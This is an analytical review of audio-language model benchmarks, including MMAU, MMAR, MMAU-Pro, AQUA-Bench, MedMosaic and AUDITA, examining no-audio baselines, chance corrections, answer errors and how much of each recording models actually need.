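The full recording improved accuracy by only 11 points on LongAudioSpan and 17 on VoiceGiraffe compared with no audio. Replacing it with the marked passages added another 18 and 23 points, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the relevant passage, an ability that tests on short clips barely measure. On VoiceGiraffe, the model did better with one minute it had selected itself than with the full recording. It could therefore recognise useful evidence in a short window but often failed to use it when given the whole recording.

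The transcript produced higher scores than the full recording on LongAudioSpan partly because most of the questions are about what people say. On VoiceGiraffe's questions about sounds and voices, Hsu and colleagues gave the model the marked passages as either audio or text. It answered 67.9% correctly from the audio and 48.4% from the transcript.

Questions about repeated events were harder still. The researchers used recordings from LongAudioSpan, each with one to three inserted changes of the same kind, such as birdsong or a stretch of silence. The model had to say how many there were and when a particular one occurred, then answer two questions about what people were saying at that point. It got credit only for answers before its first mistake. Given the full recording, Qwen3-Omni scored 17.2 out of 100, compared with 10.9 for random guessing. When the researchers added detectors trained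 on similar changes and a method for estimating which occurrence was which, the score rose to 60.7.

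## MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro: broad tests taken without the audio

MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro each combine questions about speech, music and other sounds, and the questions are meant to require reasoning about a recording. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on training a model to improve its own reasoning about audio, calls MMAU "widely adopted as the primary evaluation" in its field and uses the other two as further tests. Yet eight audio-language models averaged 34 to 45% correct when given only the questions, compared with 50 to 69% when they also had the recordings. Guessing explains part of the score without audio, but on MMAU the models keep nearly half of their advantage over chance when the sound is removed.

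### What the tests contain

In *MMAU*, Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues (2024) argue that transcription and scene recognition don't demand complex reasoning, so a good test should require more than these tasks. They took recordings from 13 existing collections and had experts write questions that draw on 27 skills, such as working out which speaker has which role in a conversation. All the questions are multiple-choice, and GPT-4 added some of the answer options.

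Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected new recordings from internet videos for *MMAR*. Many contain natural mixtures of speech, music and other sounds, whereas AIR-Bench created such mixtures artificially. The questions range from the physical properties of a sound to its cultural meaning.

*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with MMAU's, added recordings of up to ten minutes, questions about two or three clips at once, and two-channel recordings that preserve the direction of sounds. Most questions are multiple-choice, but 625 are open-ended and 87 test whether a model follows spoken instructions.

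| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2024 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Questions | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,305 |
| Average recording | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Random guessing | 26.0% | 29.3% | 23.4% |
| People | 82.2% | – | 77.9% |
| Best audio-language model at publication | 53.0% | 65.6% | 59.2% |
| Best of eight open models, 2026 | 77.4% | 70.3% | 59.5% |

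The last row comes from *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, the 2026 audit that also tested models without the recordings. The best model in all three columns is a version of Qwen3-Omni. *AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) measured 79.3% for Audio Flamingo 3 on MMAU, three points below the human score. MMAU-Pro seems to leave more room for improvement, though the audit used only its multiple-choice questions and included no commercial models, which may do better.

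The MMAU figures for people and for the 2026 models come from test-mini, a subset of 1,000 questions. Sakshi's team intended test-mini as a development split and kept the other 9,000 questions as the main test. *AudioRSI* and the audit both report test-mini scores, which may therefore be biased upwards.

An MMAR question about the depth of a well shows what these tests mean by reasoning. The model has to measure the eight seconds between the release of an object and the sound of its impact. That time includes both the fall and the sound's return, so if the fall takes t seconds and sound travels at 340 metres per second:

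4.9t² = 340(8 − t)

This gives a fall of about 7.2 seconds and a depth of about 257 metres, so the right option is "200–300 m". A model that measures six seconds instead of eight gets about 151 metres and picks the wrong range, even if its physics and arithmetic are correct. A model can also pick the right range by luck.

Ma and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers from one model, Audio-Reasoner, by cause. They attributed 37 to perception, 20 to reasoning and 9 to missing knowledge. The other 34 had causes such as misread instructions or a final answer that contradicted the model's reasoning. On MMAU, Sakshi's team attributed 55% of Qwen2-Audio's errors and 64% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's to perception. Although these are presented as reasoning tests, the models they were first tried on failed more often at perceiving the sound than at reasoning about it.

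### The questions without the recordings

In the audit, researchers at National Taiwan University tested each model on the questions with and without the recordings. The test without recordings is the same no-audio baseline that revealed the weakness of Clotho-AQA. They also tested each model's text backbone, the text-only language model that its developers started from.

| Average of eight models | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
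|---|---|---|---|
| With the recording | 68.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Without the recording | 44.6% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| Text backbone | 37.4% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

One MMAU question asks the model to identify the source of "the moo sound". Anyone who knows the word "moo" can answer "cow" without listening, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model recognised the animal from the audio.

Other cues are harder to spot. Kumar and colleagues had language models reword the MMAU-Pro questions, then tested two audio-language models on the new versions with the same recordings. GPT-4o's wording raised accuracy from 37.5% to 41.3% for one model and from 43.4% to 48.6% for the other. The team think machine-written wording steers models towards the right answer, but it may also just be easier for them to process.

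On average, the audio-language models scored higher without the recordings than their text backbones did. Training on audio therefore seems to have made them better at answering questions about recordings they weren't given. Two of the models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, share a backbone, which makes the effect of their training easier to compare.

| Without the recording | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
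|---|---|---|---|
| Shared backbone (Qwen2.5-7B) | 45.5% | 35.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.7% | 41.3% | 39.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 60.9% | 33.1% | 44.1% |

Audio Flamingo 3 beats the backbone by 15 points on MMAU and 13 on MMAU-Pro, but falls slightly behind it on MMAR. If training had only improved its general knowledge of sounds, it would probably have gained on all three. Several of the model's developers also worked on MMAU and MMAU-Pro, but not on MMAR, so its training questions may resemble those two tests in style or subject. That could raise its scores even if no test questions had leaked into the training data. The audit doesn't investigate the cause.

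### How much of the score is guessing

The audit's main finding is that models retain 60 to 72% of their accuracy without audio. This figure is the accuracy without the recording divided by the accuracy with it. The ratio overstates the problem, because a model that learns nothing from the text will still guess some answers correctly. If a model scores 50% with the recording and 25% by guessing without it, it "retains" half its accuracy.

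A fairer comparison subtracts the chance level from both scores. With F as the accuracy with the recording, N as the accuracy without it and c as the chance level:

share retained above chance = (N − c) / (F − c)

For MMAU, this is (44.6 − 25) / (68.6 − 25), or 45%. The next table applies the formula to all three tests, using the audit's chance levels. The corrected shares are calculated from the audit's averages and do not appear in the paper.

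| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accuracy retained | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Share retained above chance | 45% | 29% | 42% |

MMAR's share is probably even lower. The audit sets chance at 25%, which is too low because some questions have only two or three options instead of four. Ma and colleagues give a random-guessing score of 29.3%, which reduces the share to 18%. The problem is therefore much smaller for MMAR than the headline suggests, but it is still serious for MMAU and MMAU-Pro.

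Models also vary widely around these averages. On MMAU, DeSTA-2.5 scored 65.2% with the recordings and 28.1% without them, so it retained 8% of its advantage over chance. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0% with the recordings and 60.9% without them, so it retained 72%.

Audio Flamingo 3's ten-point lead over DeSTA-2.5 on MMAU is therefore poor evidence that it understands sound better, because the MMAU totals alone don't show whether the lead came from the sound or the text. It may still understand sound better, since adding the recordings on MMAR raised its accuracy by 26 points and DeSTA-2.5's by 20.

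Subtracting one score from the other doesn't show how much a model used the sound, either. On MMAU, the models on average answered 39.5% of the questions correctly both with and without the recording. In many of those cases, they may have recognised the sound but not needed it. They answered another 29.1% correctly only with the recording, and about 5% only without it. Some of that last group must be lucky guesses, and the other two groups probably include some as well.

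The correction for chance is also imperfect, because it assumes that a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Two of the text backbones scored about 20% on MMAU-Pro, where chance is 25.9% according to the audit. They probably declined to answer some questions or replied in a form that the scoring program couldn't match to an option. If the audio-language models sometimes did the same, the no-audio scores understate how much the text alone reveals about the answers.

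### Why the makers thought the tests were sound

All three teams had checked whether models used the recordings, mainly by replacing them with random noise. On MMAU, the scores of two early models, MuLLaMa and SALMONN, hardly changed, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and others did much worse. On MMAR, every model tested lost accuracy, though Qwen2.5-Omni stayed slightly above chance. Ma's team had told question writers, reviewers and inspectors to make sure the text alone didn't give away the answer, but concludes that subtle cues got through anyway.

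Kumar and colleagues are more confident about MMAU-Pro, writing that the drop in accuracy under noise shows that its questions "contain minimal exploitable language cues". Their results support this for some models but not others.

| Model | Noise | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31.3% | 46.1% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 47.2% | 51.7% |

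Audio Flamingo 3 scored only 4.5 points higher with the real recordings than with noise. With noise alone, it kept 84% of its advantage over the 23.4% expected from guessing.

Noise is also a different condition from no audio. The audit omitted the recordings entirely because earlier work had found that even silence can disturb a model's answers. Noise may disturb them too, in which case the lower score partly reflects that disturbance and underestimates what a model can do with the text. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 39.3% without audio in the audit, well above its 30.6% with noise, though the two studies used somewhat different sets of questions.

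Kumar's team also gave the MMAU-Pro questions to five text-only language models, which scored between 16.3% and 32.9%. They conclude that language cues alone are not enough to solve the test. Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.3%, well below chance, which suggests a problem with the answers or the scoring. The same model scored 31.2% in the audit. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.9% in Kumar's test but only 20.3% in the audit.

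Such differences may come from how each team turned a reply into a choice. Kumar's team converted the reply and the options to vectors and took the closest option. The audit looked for a clearly stated choice and passed the remaining replies to Claude Haiku 4.5. On 185 replies in awkward formats, Haiku agreed with human annotators 97.2% of the time, while the official text-matching rules for MMAU and MMAR agreed only 26.0% of the time. A low no-audio score is therefore reassuring only if the tested model chose an option each time.

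### How much of a recording the models need

The audit's second main finding is that very few questions require the whole recording. The researchers cut each recording into two, three, four or five equal pieces and gave the model one piece at a time. They looked at the questions that a model had answered correctly with the full recording but not with no audio. The model answered only 3.0 to 4.2% of these wrongly on every piece, depending on the test.

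This rule makes it easy to pass by luck, because one correct answer from any piece is enough. If a model guesses independently among four options for each of n pieces, the probability that it is right at least once is:

1 − 0.75ⁿ

Pure guessing would succeed 44% of the time with two pieces and 76% with five. The paper doesn't specify whether the rule covered one way of cutting the recording or all four. If it covered all four, the model had 14 attempts at each question, and pure guessing would succeed 98% of the time. The well question, for example, needs the whole recording because no single piece contains both the release and the impact, but a model that guesses a depth range for each piece will probably pick the right one at least once.

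The paper doesn't calculate these probabilities either, and they probably overstate the role of luck, because a model that gets nothing useful from a piece may repeat the wrong answer it gave without any audio instead of guessing again. Still, if the rule used five pieces and the guesses were independent, the published figures would be consistent with 13 to 18% of the audio-dependent questions needing more than one piece, so the reported 3.0 to 4.2% is best treated as a minimum.

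The audit's other measure averages accuracy over the pieces, so a single lucky answer has little effect. The table shows the eight models' average with the whole recording, half of it, and none of it.

| Questions | Whole | Half | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, speech | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.5% |
| MMAU, sounds | 72.8% | 68.3% | 47.2% |
| MMAU, music | 65.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% |
| MMAR, speech | 61.9% | 52.7% | 34.9% |
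| MMAU-Pro, speech | 57.6% | 49.6% | 33.0% |
| MMAU-Pro, sounds | 44.5% | 43.7% | 41.6% |

Models keep most of the benefit of the audio when they hear only half the recording, so the audit's weaker claim, that models can answer most questions from part of a clip, holds up. Scores drop most on speech questions, presumably because the missing half may contain the crucial words. For music, five seconds of a ten-second clip is often enough to recognise an instrument or a genre. That isn't a flaw in a question about instruments, but it means that a high MMAU score is weak evidence that a model can follow a recording from beginning to end.

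The last row is more worrying because the whole recording raised accuracy on MMAU-Pro's questions about sounds by only three points. People scored 78.2% in this category, so the recordings evidently contain useful information. The models mostly failed to use it, but the text helped them score well above the 28.3% expected from guessing.

The models scored slightly higher on MMAU-Pro's open-ended questions without the recordings (67.9%) than with them (66.0%). A language model grades these answers against a reference answer and is also instructed to consider relevance, completeness and clarity. A fluent, plausible answer may therefore score well even if the tested model made it up.

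### Errors in the questions and answers

Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025), in *ORCA*, found faults in the tests while collecting human grades for free-form answers. They used 2,000 questions, half from MMAU and half from MMAR. The graders, who included 37 volunteers from a speech-technology workshop, could flag a question or its reference answer as faulty. After reviewing the flags, the researchers reworded 402 questions and corrected 73 reference answers.

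The first number probably overstates the problem for multiple-choice tests, because the graders didn't get the answer options, and a question that is vague without them can be clear with them. The 73 wrong answers matter more. They affect 3.0% of the questions in MMAU and 4.3% of those in MMAR. ORCA found 43 wrong answers in MMAR, and the two best models in the audit were six questions apart on that test.

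The graders flagged 95 of 384 questions sampled from MMAU-Pro, which shares several authors with ORCA. Most of these were unclear or couldn't be answered without the answer options. The graders marked 19 reference answers as wrong, about 5% of the sample, but the team didn't review these flags or correct the questions.

Some questions have no clear right answer. One asks which attributes of a recording of a very fast, aggressive drum solo "bring a contrast in humor". The reference answer is the contrast between the instrument and the genre. A model answered that the contrast was between serious, intense music and the playfulness of a clown. Four people rated this answer 1, 3, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. The ORCA team built a scoring model that predicts such disagreement, and the predicted disagreement tends to be higher for questions that people have flagged. These predictions could help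 benchmark makers find doubtful questions, but someone still has to listen to the recording and decide.

### More options, or no right option

Offering more answers reduces lucky guesses. Kumar's team tested 177 MMAU-Pro questions with three options and again with ten, and concluded that the longer lists are substantially harder. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 37.8% and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 43.5% to 38.9%.

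The score expected from guessing also fell, from 33.3% to 10%, which can explain the whole decline. After the usual correction for guessing, the share of questions that the model can answer rises from 27% to 31% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 15% to 32% for Qwen2.5-Omni. These estimates are rough because there are so few questions, but they provide no evidence that the extra options made the models worse at finding the answer. The longer lists do make an accuracy score easier to interpret, because guessing contributes less to it.

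Nearly all the multiple-choice questions in *MedMosaic* (Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) have ten options. The benchmark has 46,701 questions about medical audio, including coughs, heart and lung sounds, and conversations between doctors and patients. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 10.7% on multiple-choice questions about short conversations, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% on the same questions and 68.1% overall, the best result of the 13 models.

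Gemini 3 Flash wrote MedMosaic's questions and reference answers, so the high scores of other Gemini models may partly reflect similar judgement. Two healthcare professionals reviewed 145 questions between them. They accepted 72.4% unchanged, wanted minor revisions to 22.8% and rejected 4.8%. If the sample is typical, an expert would reject more than 2,000 questions in the full benchmark. The instructions for generating questions ruled out any that a model could answer from medical knowledge alone, but Rajgarhia and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes answered from cues in the question when they had no access to the audio, which can inflate their scores.

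Even when the list of options is long, a model can assume that one of them is right. AQUA-Bench tests models on questions where none is. Kuan and Lee altered questions from MMAU and from three sets covering animal sounds, musical instruments and vocal sounds. In one version, they removed the correct option and added "none of the above". In another, they replaced the options with irrelevant ones, such as emotions for a question about an instrument. In the third, they asked for something the recording can't reveal, such as the colour of a barking dog. They counted a model's answer to an altered question only if it had got the original right.

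| Questions with the right option removed | Original accuracy | Chose "none of the above" | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds, Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% | 31.9% |
| Animal sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% | 59.1% |
| MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 | 79.3% | 48.5% | 68.6% |
| MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni | 75.4% | 28.3% | 59.3% |

Qwen2.5-Omni named almost every animal correctly, but when the right animal was missing from the list, it usually chose a wrong one. In normal use, this could produce a confident but false report. Errors in recognizing sounds can't fully explain the models' wrong choices, because they did better when Kuan and Lee asked them to reason first about whether the question had an answer. Telling them to choose "none of the above" when no option fits also helped every model.

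AQUA-Bench reveals a habit that MMAU's format hides, but some of its questions can still be answered from the text alone. A model can reject "happy" as a type of instrument, or refuse to name a dog's colour, without hearing anything. A model that always chose "none of the above" would also get full marks on the altered questions. Ruling this out would require offering the same option on questions that do have an answer and checking that the model avoids it.

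### Trivia that the text doesn't give away

*AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) returns to questions written by people. Of its 9,690 questions, 6,460 come from audio quizzes and ask, for example, who recorded a song or which film a theme is from. Their wording reveals very little about the answer, since there are thousands of possible answers. The other 3,230 come from older datasets, including Clotho-AQA, and are there for comparison.

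The researchers recruited people from online quiz communities and tested 18 models. Each question had a free-form version and a version with four options.

| | Free-form | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.1% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 17.0% | 39.2% |
| Average of 18 models | 8.9% | 15.7% |
| Models given only the text | about 0% | 1.3% |

People did far better than the best model on both versions, but they gave only 1,517 answers in all, so most questions can have had only a few human answers, if any. To allow for this, Kabir's team used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each participant's ability together. This allows participants who answered different questions to be compared on one scale, and humans were still well ahead.

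The 1.3% in the last row is weak evidence that nobody can answer AUDITA from the text, because random guessing would score 25%. A model that answered every question would have to know which option to avoid to be wrong almost 99% of the time. More likely, the models declined to answer, or the scoring program didn't recognise their answers. The average of 15.7% with audio is also below chance. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to a systematic preference for plausible wrong options, which is possible at that level, but missing answers could also explain it. The free-form control is more convincing, since a model has almost no chance of guessing the name of a song.

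AUDITA's solution introduces a different problem, because its questions test knowledge as well as hearing. A model may represent a melody accurately and still not know who wrote it. When Kabir's team classified the models' errors, they attributed 78% to missing knowledge and 22% to perception or the use of acoustic cues. The quiz players had an advantage because they regularly practise this kind of question. Someone with excellent hearing but no interest in pop music or film would also do badly.
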